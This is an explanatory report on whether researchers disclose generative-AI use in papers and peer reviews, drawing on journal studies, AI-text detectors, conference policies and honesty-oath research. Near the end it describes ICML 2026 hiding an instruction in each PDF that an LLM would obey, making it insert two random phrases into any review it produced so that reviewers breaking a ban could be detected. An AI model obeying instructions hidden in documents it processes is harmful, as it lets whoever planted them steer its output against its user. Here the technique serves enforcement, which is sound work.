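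Evanko and Di Natale work for the American Association for Cancer Research, which publishes ten journals. For *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, they ran an AI-text detector on the abstracts of all research manuscripts submitted to the association from 2021 to 2024. It flagged 23% of those from 2024. Nature's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* reports that in the first half of 2025 the detector flagged 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of all submissions. Even if every disclosure came with a flagged manuscript, three quarters of the flagged manuscripts had none.

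In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgements of 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* and found 15 that mentioned using an LLM for the writing.

| Study | Where authors disclosed | Period | Manuscripts | Share disclosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Methods or acknowledgements of published papers | Since 2023 | 75,172 | 0.1% |
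| Wolfrath and colleagues | Acknowledgements of published papers | January 2022 to March 2025 | 7,251 | 0.2% |
| Perlis and colleagues | Submission form, JAMA Network | September 2023 to May 2025 | 82,829 | 2.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Submission form, BMJ Group | April to November 2024 | 25,114 | 5.7% |
| Cancer journals, as reported by Nature | Statement to the journal | January to June 2025 | 7,177 | 9% |

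Asking each author directly seems to produce many more disclosures than posting a rule on a website. The rows differ in field, date and kind of disclosure, but *JAMA Network Open* appears in two of them. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts submitted there. Among published articles, the rate would be only about 0.4% even if all 15 acknowledgements dated from after the journal began asking. The rates differ partly because Wolfrath and colleagues counted only help with writing. Some declarations may also have stayed on the form, where readers cannot see them.

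Rejection may account for more of it. In the later JAMA Network count, disclosure was more common among manuscripts that editors rejected before review, or authors withdrew, than among those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. Editors may be rejecting weak papers, which AI now helps people produce, but an author could take the pattern as proof that disclosure reduces their chances of publication. At the cancer journals, flagged manuscripts were also much more likely to fail before peer review, although most of their authors had disclosed nothing. Neither study can rule out an extra penalty for disclosing.

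In late 2023, the cancer journals also banned reviewers from using AI. The number of flagged reviews fell that quarter and then started rising again. Evanko and Di Natale describe the fall as more than 50%, but their counts fell from 46 to 34, a drop of about 26% that could easily be chance. If the drop was real, reviewers may have expected checks at first and then stopped expecting them.

### Detector errors

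Comparisons between disclosures and flagged papers depend on the detector's accuracy. For the cancer journals, Evanko and Di Natale could measure false alarms because almost nobody submitted chatbot text before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The detector, made by Pangram Labs, flagged 40 of 18,467 earlier abstracts, or 0.22%. At that rate, about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts it flagged in 2024 would be mistakes, which hardly affects the estimate of 23%.

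Wolfrath and colleagues used a different detector, Originality.AI, and their results are less clear. It flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before ChatGPT, so as many as a fifth of the 11.3% it flagged in March 2025 could be errors. It flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors had acknowledged using an LLM for writing. Either it missed the other nine, or an LLM wrote less than 10% of their text, the minimum the tool is designed to detect.

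Even with a low error rate, one publisher would wrongly flag 26 authors a year, putting them under suspicion of lying. Many more would come under suspicion for something the rules allow, because the Pangram detector could not distinguish editing or translation from drafting. The software may give the same result for an author who only had an LLM correct her grammar, and was right not to declare it, as for one who had it write the abstract.

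The risk is greater for people writing in a second language, who often rely on common words and stock phrases, because some detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing. Wolfrath and colleagues warn that this may have affected their results, which were highest in global health. At the cancer journals, authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have their text flagged. Most of that difference probably reflects real AI use, since the detector made so few mistakes on older abstracts and LLMs are most helpful to those who struggle with English. But Evanko and Di Natale give no separate error rate for second-language writers. If it is several times the average, a penalty based on the detector would fall hardest on honest second-language writers and would deter them less.

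Avi Staiman, whose company edits papers by non-native English speakers, advises publishers not to buy AI detectors. In *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use*, on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, he argues that detectors are unreliable and imply that AI help with writing is forbidden, which most publishers deny. He reports a surge in clients asking his company to remove traces of AI from their texts. These requests suggest that some authors respond to the prospect of detection by hiding the evidence, although they may do so for fear of a false accusation.

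### Confusion or concealment

Authors may fail to disclose AI use because they don't know that they should or because they don't want to. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) summarises an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers. Of those surveyed, 74% were unclear about what AI use they should disclose, and 44% worried that disclosure would make others think less of their work. Only 36% kept records of their AI use during research.

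On these figures, confusion is the more common problem, but the two reasons overlap. Since 74% and 44% add up to 118%, at least 18% of respondents must have had both. One respondent admitted to making AI use undetectable because they were unsure what to disclose. Confusion is also the more comfortable reason to give a publisher. Being unsure whether to declare a grammar tool is different from being unsure whether to declare a chatbot that drafted the discussion section.

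Authors can reasonably be confused about whether to declare borderline uses of AI. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals require disclosure when AI revises or edits a text but not when it checks the grammar. Staiman notes that word processors and search engines now have AI built in, so some authors use it without realising. One researcher told Staiman that he discloses AI use only for tasks he could not have done himself. Perlis and his co-authors, replying to a reader in *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, also suspect that authors disagree about which uses they should disclose.

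Authors may also choose not to disclose their AI use. The studies showing that disclosure lowers trust suggest one reason, and Matsubara adds that authors don't know how journals will judge a disclosure. Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers in using AI, says that fear of repercussions is the main reason they give him. He also says that a thorough disclosure can take hours and that some authors know publishers rarely check. His evidence comes from conversations rather than a sample, and his business depends on authors who worry about such things, but his account closely fits the deterrence condition. Perlis told MedPage Today that "we simply have to trust authors to be honest", which implies that the probability of detection is near zero.

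In the later JAMA Network count, 68% of disclosures were for correcting or refining language, the use that journals are most likely to exempt, and only 5.5% were for drafting. Fewer than one submission in 500 therefore disclosed that AI had drafted any of the text. If authors failed to disclose AI use only because they were confused about minor uses, they should have disclosed major uses more reliably. Drafting with AI may have been rare, or some authors may have evaded the question by describing drafting as help with language.

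How harshly to judge an author also depends on what the journal asked. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Bradford quotes Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, as saying he would call non-disclosure "a lie". He was talking about the papers in He and Bu's study, most of which made no statement about AI use. The word better fits a BMJ author who has ChatGPT write a section and then answers "no" to the form's question about AI use.

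Many authors who don't disclose light AI editing are probably confused about whether they have to, while those who let AI write whole passages and deny it when asked are more likely to be hiding it. Nobody has measured the size of either group. The cancer journals could start to do so, because they have a detector score and a disclosure for each manuscript. If authors whose manuscripts score highest disclose no more often than those with borderline scores, confusion about minor uses cannot be the main reason for not disclosing.

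In August 2026 the JAMA Network published a table of AI uses and whether each is acceptable, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). This may soon provide a second test. If authors had failed to disclose AI use mainly because the rules confused them, disclosures there should now rise well above the earlier trend.

### Asking authors to declare that they used no AI

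When a paper contains no statement about AI, its authors may have used no AI, used it in an exempt way, overlooked the rule or broken it. Gray argues that more comprehensive disclosure requirements are urgent, and some journals have begun to require a statement from everyone. Since June 2026, *Artivate*, a journal on entrepreneurship in the arts, has required every author to say whether they used generative AI (*New Generative AI policy*, 2026). The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require an explicit AI disclosure statement in every published manuscript. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) promise no "penalty" for using AI.

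Under such a rule, an author who hides AI use has to lie, which strengthens both the moral commitment and the case for a penalty. Perlis thinks the question also helps by making authors consider, at least briefly, that they are responsible for the content. This is the reminder mechanism again, and nobody has tested whether the reminder leads authors to check the output more carefully.

The gain will probably be limited, because BMJ Group and the JAMA Network already ask every author about AI use on their submission forms, and about 95% or more declared none. Authors may be more careful about declaring no use in a published statement than on a private form, because co-authors and readers can see it. The statement is also hard to interpret if the exemptions remain. At the *Journal of Science Communication*, authors who used AI only for routine editing write a statement that begins "No AI",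 so readers cannot tell an article that an LLM translated from one written without any AI. Without exemptions, trivial disclosures may make important ones harder to notice. For example, Jackson discloses in the *JCI* editorial that she used Google searches, which provide AI overviews.

PLOS, the publisher of *PLOS ONE*, seems to have moved towards requiring less disclosure of AI use. As of April 2026, its policy covered any contribution by AI tools to a study or an article's contents, according to *PLOS AI Guidelines*, a summary by the editing company Enago. On 2 December 2026, Routledge and the staff editors of *PLOS Medicine* announced a revision meant to clarify what authors should disclose, in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*. Authors must disclose AI use that generates or revises content, but not improvements to spelling or grammar, according to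 *PLOS Medicine AI policy*, a guide from Manusights, a company that sells manuscript reviews. Authors therefore don't have to declare the most trivial uses, but they still have to decide when a change to the wording counts as revising content.

Elsevier's policy comes closest to allowing an audit. The publisher tells authors to keep a separate record of their AI use, which may include logs, prompts and drafts with tracked changes, and to be able to provide it if an editor asks. But a missing record doesn't show that an author used no AI, because the author may have used it and kept nothing. Nearly two thirds of researchers in the Oxford survey did not keep such records.

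## What authors wrote when ICLR and EMNLP asked about AI use

At the medical publishers that asked every author about AI, about 95% or more declared no AI use. Authors at two computer-science conferences answered very differently. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Arati Mohapatra and Danish Pruthi searched 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and found a statement about AI use in 12,577 (64%). They also found such statements in 1,290 (40%) of the 3,216 papers accepted in 2025 by EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing.

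Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an LLM, did the searching. It made no mistakes on 100 papers that people had also checked, though its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Gemini then labelled each statement with the tasks and details it mentioned. On a sample of 100 statements, its labels matched those of three human annotators about as well as the annotators matched each other.

The two percentages measure slightly different things. For ICLR, Gemini counted statements that the authors had used no AI, while for EMNLP it skipped papers whose authors had answered "no" to the checklist question about AI use. The ICLR figure also includes rejected papers.

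### What readers wanted to know

Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI help with each of 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always). They rated generating synthetic data (artificial examples used in place of collected ones) highest. Proposing new hypotheses was near the top, at 3.54, while editing text was among the five lowest. The table compares some of these ratings with the share of statements that disclosed each task.

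| Task | Average rating | ICLR statements | EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing text | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors may be hiding the uses that readers care about most. Gray saw a similar preference for disclosing copyediting over text generation, and thinks it supports the possibility that authors conceal or downplay their AI use. But Mohapatra and Pruthi had no record of how authors actually used AI. If only 2% of the authors who made a statement had generated synthetic data with AI, a 2% disclosure rate would mean that all of them had disclosed it.

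The search method also lowers the figure for synthetic data. Mohapatra and Pruthi told Gemini to look for statements about how authors had prepared the paper and to ignore AI use described as part of the research method. One example they gave of text to ignore was a sentence about using GPT-4 to generate a dataset. A careful author would put that sentence in the methods section, so some of the disclosures counted as missing are probably there.

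The survey also has limits. Respondents volunteered, nearly two thirds had three years of research experience or less, and about half had reviewed papers for less than a year. They also disagreed widely. Their ratings depended on the task and on how much of it the AI did, rising by 0.49 points if the AI did most of the work under loose supervision and falling by 0.44 if the author did most of it.

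Respondents and authors also differed on what a statement should contain. While 71% of respondents wanted authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements did so. Nearly half of the ICLR statements listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, the detail respondents wanted least. Accepting responsibility gives someone checking a statement nothing to verify, but these lists are among the most useful details for that purpose because logs or drafts could contradict a claim such as "We did not use AI for data analysis."

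### The same statement in 95 submissions

The same statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. In it, the authors wrote that an LLM had polished the writing, that they had developed all the ideas, methods and analyses themselves, and that they took full responsibility for the content. Shared authorship, which Mohapatra and Pruthi first suspected, did not explain the repetition. The Pangram detector classified the statement itself as machine-written.

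At most one of these teams can have written the text for its own paper. The others must have copied it, perhaps from a chatbot or an earlier paper. All 95 statements could still be true. Polishing is by far the most commonly disclosed use of AI, so a stock paragraph about it will be accurate for many papers, just as a stock sentence declaring no conflict of interest is. The 95 are less than 1% of the ICLR statements, although counting only exact copies misses any with even one word changed.

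An author who considered every sentence of a boilerplate disclosure and one who pasted it without reading it submit the same text. Mohapatra and Pruthi suspect that such disclosures are "performative", made to satisfy the policy and not to inform readers. They could test this by running a detector on the 95 papers and on papers whose authors described their editing in their own words. If the 95 contained much more machine-written text, that would suggest authors were using the stock paragraph to hide heavier AI use.

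### How ICLR enforced its rule

ICLR published two versions of its rule for 2026. In the author guide, ICLR asked for a separate section only if an LLM's role was significant enough to make it something like a contributor, and warned that hiding such use could lead to desk rejection. In a blog post, the programme chairs required authors to disclose any LLM use, both in the paper and on the submission form. Thousands of authors therefore disclosed light editing that they had to report under the blog post's rule but not under the author guide's.

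On 19 November 2025, about two months after the submission deadline, ICLR (2025) announced that it would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed LLM use. It would use detectors only to select papers for closer inspection. ICLR promised to act only if an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees reviews, found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references.

LLMs sometimes cite plausible-sounding papers that do not exist, and authors who look up their references will notice. ICLR (2026) explains that software extracted the references from submissions and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper, so at least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a reference confirmed to be invented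 and let authors appeal.

ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions, about 4%, but did not publish how many had invented references or undisclosed AI use. Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics* gives a higher total of 907, up from 148 in 2025 and 54 in 2024. At the 2025 rate, ICLR would have desk-rejected about 250 papers in 2026, roughly 500 fewer than the official total. ICLR attributes part of the rise to invented references, but it also desk-rejected papers for other reasons, such as harassment of reviewers after their names leaked.

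The chairs of ICLR 2027 report that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no reviewer among their authors, and that a quarter of these were desk-rejected. That would be about 980 papers, more than either total, so the figures must be rounded or come from different sets of papers.

An invented reference shows that the authors did not check their work, but not whether they disclosed AI use truthfully. ICLR would have rejected the paper even if they had disclosed everything. In the deterrence condition, ICLR raised p for authors who did not check their references, but p stayed close to zero for those who let an LLM write the paper, checked the references and did not disclose the AI use.

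There may have been many such authors. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that a detector found more than 50% AI content in 9% of the submissions, or about 1,750 papers. If these papers were as likely as the others to include a statement on AI use, more than 600 had none. Others may have disclosed only using AI to polish the text.

At EMNLP, invented references got through both peer review and the checklist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports invented references in more than 100 papers, about 3% of those EMNLP accepted in 2025 for its main proceedings and a companion volume. In 2026, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted over 100 papers and then desk-rejected them because they contained invented references. Its organisers wrote that the rule applied whether a person or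 an LLM had made up the reference. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes how ICML also used desk rejection that year, against reviewers who had broken a rule on AI use.

### A penalty for the statement itself

The position-paper track at NeurIPS 2026, for papers that argue a point of view, came closer to punishing false statements. Authors had to write the paper themselves and could use AI only for copyediting or similar changes. They also had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The NeurIPS chairs then split each paper into passages of about 100 words and calculated the share that the Pangram detector flagged.

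Papers with a share of 90% were desk-rejected whatever their authors had declared. A share of 50% was enough if the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing, and 22 of the 178 desk rejections were on this ground. For another 123 papers, the chairs asked for evidence, such as a version history showing what the paper contained before AI edited it, which made this an audit.

About 600 papers reached the 50% mark, and the chairs took action against 301. Under the chairs' rules, the other 300 or so must have included a declaration of some AI use, which protected them at a score where a denial would have led to action. This reverses the usual incentive, since disclosure normally can only hurt authors. Authors can still admit only to copyediting when an LLM wrote whole passages.

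Because of the lower threshold, a detector error would hurt someone who truthfully declares no AI use more than it would hurt a declared user. The risk seems small, since none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, written before ChatGPT, reached 50% in the chairs' tests with longer passages. Their evidence that the detector can distinguish permitted editing from drafting is weaker, since it comes from only ten text samples.

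### Why the rates were higher than in journals

He and Bu found disclosures in only 0.1% of journal papers, but they searched papers going back to 2023 for statements about writing, and many journals exempt light editing. BMJ Group is a better comparison with EMNLP because both asked every author about AI use. Authors disclosed it in 5.7% of BMJ Group manuscripts, compared with 40% of EMNLP papers, so asking everyone is not enough to produce a high disclosure rate.

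The field probably explains a good deal of this. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey in which researchers in quantitative or experimental fields, including computer science, were more open to using AI and to disclosing that use. If readers already assume that most authors use AI, admitting it also carries less stigma, as in Fourie's model.

The BMJ Group manuscripts date from 2024 and the ICLR submissions from September 2025. That difference matters too, because AI writing can spread quickly in a year. In the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, the share of sampled submissions with at least half of their text flagged rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026.

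ICLR also offered a separate section outside the page limit and threatened a penalty. Either could have helped raise its rate above EMNLP's, but so could counting statements that denied AI use. The threat was fairly vague when authors submitted, since the firmer announcement came in November. To separate these influences, a conference could show the desk-rejection warning to a random half of its authors and compare their statements.

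### Disclosure task by task

Mohapatra and Pruthi want conferences to replace the general question with a list of tasks. They would make disclosure mandatory for tasks rated 3.5 or higher in their survey, recommended for those between 2.5 and 3.5, and optional for the rest. In their template, authors list which of the mandatory-disclosure tasks they used AI for, which they did without AI, and which don't apply. Authors then explain how they reviewed the AI's work and take responsibility for it.

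The explicit denials are the template's main strength. As at the journals that require a statement from everyone, an author who had an LLM propose the hypothesis must admit it or lie, rather than leave it out. Honest authors would also have a dated record to cite if a detector wrongly flagged their work.

The cut-offs are less convincing. Proposing hypotheses scored 0.04 points above the mandatory threshold, so another sample of 109 people could easily have moved it down a category. Translation falls into the recommended group. Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that disclosing it would reveal who is not a native English speaker, so they suggest hiding such statements from reviewers. A list of tasks also gives little information about how much of each task the AI did, which changed the survey ratings by almost a full point.

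ICLR has adopted much of this approach for its compulsory section in 2027. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* contains nearly the same template but requires more disclosures, including translation. Some boundaries between required and recommended disclosures are unclear. The policy requires authors to disclose that AI implemented their methods but only recommends disclosing that it created or edited code, and in machine learning these are often the same thing. It also only recommends disclosing that AI drafted parts of the paper.

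Leysen and colleagues read 160 of the statements submitted under the new rule, and all of them mentioned using AI, though one did so only as part of the paper's method. Of the other 159 statements, 61 reported help with the text at most, 37 also reported help with code, 37 reported help with the research itself, and 24 described AI doing research work largely on its own. About 62% of the 159 disclosed more than help with the text. In 2026, only 16% of ICLR statements mentioned code. The longer list may have drawn out more disclosures, but AI tools for coding and research also improved during the year.

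Most of the new statements include a sentence taking responsibility, compared with 23% the year before. The conference's template supplies that sentence, so authors can include it without checking anything more carefully than before, and the increase isn't evidence that their conduct changed.

Leysen and colleagues also found vague statements, such as that AI had assisted "with writing this paper" or with "research development", which don't specify what the AI did. Some authors who mentioned experiments wrote that AI had "helped" run them, which could mean that it fixed one script or did nearly all the work. Other fields have not yet settled the basic questions about disclosure. A discussion document from the International Science Council (2026) on a global standard still lists as open which uses authors should disclose, where, and in what structure.

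### The dispute in mathematics

In mathematics, some researchers doubt that disclosure is needed. *The Disclosure Tax* (2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, argues that readers can check a proof whatever its origin. Mathematicians do not footnote a colleague who suggested an idea over coffee, and by this reasoning they need not footnote an LLM. On this view, disclosure should cover only what affects how a reader evaluates the result.

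Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, takes the opposite view. He is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who served on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. He judged that at least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him were poor and relied heavily on AI. One received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and missed that the later proofs had no substance. The team behind another submission admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether a machine-written paper could fool human referees, and planned to train their system on the reviews.

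His experience weakens the argument that a proof can be judged without knowing how it was written. SODA guarantees only that reviewers will read the first ten pages, so later proofs may go unchecked even if anyone could check them. If authors truthfully stated that an LLM wrote those proofs, reviewers would know where to look. The argument is stronger when a computer has verified the proof, because its correctness no longer depends on anyone's diligence.

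SODA already required disclosure, but Kretschmer found the rule too vague to be useful. Violators rarely faced discipline, and few of the honest authors gave enough detail to help. He therefore wants journals and conferences to make detailed disclosure mandatory. His own essay does this by naming the model he used and listing the tasks, which included searching for legal precedents and recalling words he knew only by their definition.

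More detail would make honest statements more useful to reviewers, but it would do little about authors who never read their own paper. Appealing to their conscience would not have worked, and their LLM would have filled in a longer form too. Kretschmer does not claim that disclosure would solve everything. He says SODA's rule failed partly because violators went unpunished, and rewriting the form would not change that.

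Disclosing AI use is useful even when a computer checks the proofs. In *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs*, posted in January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wanted contributors to a project on the prime number theorem, whose proofs are written for the proof checker Lean, to label AI-generated proofs. This was partly so that people training future AI systems could tell them from human work. He expected volunteers to forget, and asked whether the submission process could prompt everyone to declare either that their code was human-written or that they had used AI.

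## Reviewers who agreed not to use AI at ICML 2026

Before writing their reviews, about 11,000 reviewers at ICML 2026 agreed not to use LLMs, whereas authors who declare AI use do so after finishing their work. The reviewers also had to confirm on the review form that they had complied. The organisers then checked for violations with a method that almost never flags someone who followed the rule.

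### Promises that nobody checks

In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people who signed a declaration of accuracy at the top of a form, before filling it in, cheated less than people who signed at the bottom. In two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, people did a paid task and then reported their earnings and travel expenses on a tax form. In a third study, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom.

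Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, tried to reproduce the effect in six experiments with 5,794 people, and the position of the signature made no difference in any of them. Their team included all five of the 2012 paper's authors. The closest replication of an original experiment had 1,235 participants and could have detected an effect one-seventh as large as the one reported in 2012.

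The team also re-examined the insurance data. The two groups of customers' odometer readings already differed by more than 15,000 miles before anyone signed anything, which random assignment of so many people should have prevented. The insurance data were fake, according to *Clusterfake*, a post on Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspect research. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers give information about their joint papers.

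These results don't show that promises are useless, because the experiments mostly compared two places to sign. Kristal and colleagues had only two comparisons between signing at the bottom and not signing at all, one of them from the paper that was later withdrawn. Neither showed a difference, and the team thought this was too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) compared 21 honesty oaths with no oath. In an online game, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money from a sorting task, reported their income and paid a 35% tax on the amount they reported, which went to the Red Cross. Players could under-report without consequence. Ten of the oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

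*Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025), an account for the British Psychological Society, reports that players who took no oath withheld 21% of the tax, while those who took the most effective oath withheld 11.6%. This gap is slightly wider than the other source's 8.5 points, so the two evidently measure evasion differently. The oath's wording mattered. The most effective oath referred specifically to reporting the income from the sorting task, while oaths about character, such as "I am an honest person", had no detectable effect. Typing out the most effective oath worked better than ticking a box.

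A promise can therefore reduce lying even when nobody checks, as the moral-commitment mechanism predicts. But the players faced small temptations a few minutes after promising, whereas a reviewer has to keep her promise through weeks of work. The average oath may also be less effective than the best ones. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* pooled seven studies and found that an oath cut the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth. If 25% of a group would lie without an oath, about 21% would lie after taking one.

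### Two rules for reviewers

ICML forbade reviewers to use LLMs in 2025, then offered two policies for 2026. Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use LLMs except inadvertently, in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Under the permissive policy, they could use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

The organisers chose this arrangement after surveying past reviewers. One survey received 74 replies to 500 invitations, with about 40% strongly preferring a ban and about 30% strongly preferring to use LLMs. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) warned that people who answer such surveys may be unusually compliant, but they took the replies to mean that violations would be "non-negligible, but not rampant". They also expected enforcement to be less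 adversarial than at earlier conferences, since most reviewers under the ban would have opted in.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the conference's programme chairs, gives a clearer picture of what opting in meant. Of the 16,824 reviewers whom ICML asked, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and 50% accepted either. ICML did not place anyone under the ban who strongly preferred the permissive policy. The figures imply that about 2,700 of the reviewers under the ban had preferred it, while about 7,500 had accepted either policy. Area chairs recruited another 486 reviewers during the review period, who had to follow the ban.

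Some reviewers who accepted either policy had a limited choice. Authors could insist that reviewers of their own paper follow the ban, but any of those authors who also reviewed then had to be willing to follow it themselves. A reviewer who wanted to use an LLM may therefore have agreed to the ban because a co-author demanded it.

Reviewers under the ban would have found it hard to miss, because ICML displayed the assigned policy in each reviewer's account and again on every paper. The review form also required reviewers to tick a box affirming that they had "strictly followed" their assigned policy, above a warning that a violation could lead to the rejection of their own submissions. This attestation was specific, like the best oath in the tax game, but reviewers ticked a box instead of typing it. They also ticked it after writing the review, too late for a reminder to affect what they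 wrote.

### What the hidden phrases could prove

Before distributing the papers, ICML hid an instruction in each PDF, where an LLM would read it but a person normally would not see it. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in any review the LLM produced. Software searched the reviews for those phrases, and a person checked every match, partly to rule out cases where the reviewer had just noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

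ICML drew the two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000. The list contains

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

different pairs, so the chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion. A reviewer may well use some of the listed phrases by coincidence, but a false match requires her to use both of the phrases drawn for that paper.

If a typical human review contains eight phrases from the list, those phrases form 28 pairs. The chance that one of them matches the review's assigned pair is 28 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 500 million. Reviewers under the ban wrote roughly 53,000 reviews, so the chance of at least one false match among them would be about 0.0001, the same figure ICML gives. Eight is an invented number that fits the organisers' result, but even with 50 listed phrases in every review, the chance would be under half a percent.

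An AI-text detector cannot offer this guarantee. The Pangram detector wrongly flagged 0.22% of abstracts written before ChatGPT, and at that rate it would wrongly flag more than 100 of 53,000 human reviews. The hidden phrases are also better evidence of what a reviewer did, since they don't depend on whether the prose sounds mechanical. If a review contains both phrases, a model almost certainly processed the paper and its output ended up in the review. A match doesn't show how much of the review the model wrote, and the organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

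They found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers under the ban. Of these reviewers, 51 had the phrases in more than half of their reviews. ICML deleted the 795 reviews, removed the 51 from the reviewer pool and deleted all their other reviews. It also desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, for which 398 of the offenders were the nominated reviewers. The remaining 108 were not the nominated reviewer for any paper still under consideration. Some offenders wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility.

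### How many broke the promise

The 1% is lower than the violation rate because it is a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use LLMs. Of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, 1.5% contained the phrases. The 506 offenders were about 4.5% of the reviewers under the ban.

Even these figures are minimums. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. If one in five failed to do so, correcting for that alone would raise the count from 795 to about 1,000. Other violations leave no phrases to detect, such as when a reviewer asks a chatbot to explain a theorem but writes the whole review herself. ICML said it may have caught only "some of the most egregious and careless uses".

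Kim and colleagues also surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026, excluding those the conference had caught, and ran Pangram on a sample of reviews. The last row of the table covers only reviewers whom ICML assigned to a policy at random.

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported using an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
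| Reviews that Pangram classed as AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The survey is the most convincing evidence that many violations went undetected, because few people would falsely confess to one. Of 732 respondents who said they had worked under the ban, 165 reported using an LLM. The true share could be higher or lower, because only a small fraction of reviewers responded. Reviewers ICML had honoured for good reviewing were over-represented, but weighting the answers to correct for this changed the result by less than one percentage point. Another 124 respondents said they weren't sure which policy they had been given, and some of them may have known but preferred not to say.

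The Pangram figure is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues cite research on 50,156 reviews in which detectors often classified human reviews as machine-written after an LLM had polished them. That error would be serious under the permissive policy but matters less under the ban, which also prohibited polishing with an LLM. But reviewers could still use grammar checkers, and if these now rewrite whole sentences, Pangram may have flagged some people who kept their promise. Kim and colleagues do not report how often Pangram made such mistakes on reviews.

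Even reviewers who had asked for the ban did not always comply with it, though the exact rate of compliance is uncertain. Pangram classed 59% of their reviews as human-written, compared with 47% of reviews by people who had accepted either policy and were assigned the ban.

Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use most often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about what was acceptable. Of those who used an LLM under either policy, 76% said it saved them time. In the deterrence condition, this saved time is c, what a reviewer gives up by keeping the promise, and it grows with every paper a conference assigns them.

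Uncertainty about the rules is a more plausible excuse under the permissive policy than under a total ban. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of respondents reported at least one forbidden use. About 15% had asked an LLM to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, and 16% had used one to draft an outline or part of a review. So some reviewers broke their promises even when the policy allowed some uses. The two groups are not directly comparable, though, because most reviewers under the permissive policy had wanted to use LLMs.

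### What the random assignment adds

ICML's experiment indicates that the ban had some effect, despite the high number of violations. The organisers randomly assigned a policy to each reviewer who had accepted either one and whose assigned papers all allowed LLM use, placing 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues then ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each group, drawn from papers that both groups had reviewed.

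Pangram classed 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy, a difference of 12.8 percentage points (95% interval roughly 7 to 19). The ban reduced the share of reviews with AI text by about a fifth. Detector errors are unlikely to explain the difference, since they should affect both groups alike.

This result concerns behaviour, which the randomised trials at medical journals and *PLOS ONE* did not measure. It is also consistent with reviewers' own accounts. Of 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used an LLM, 62% mentioned the policy.

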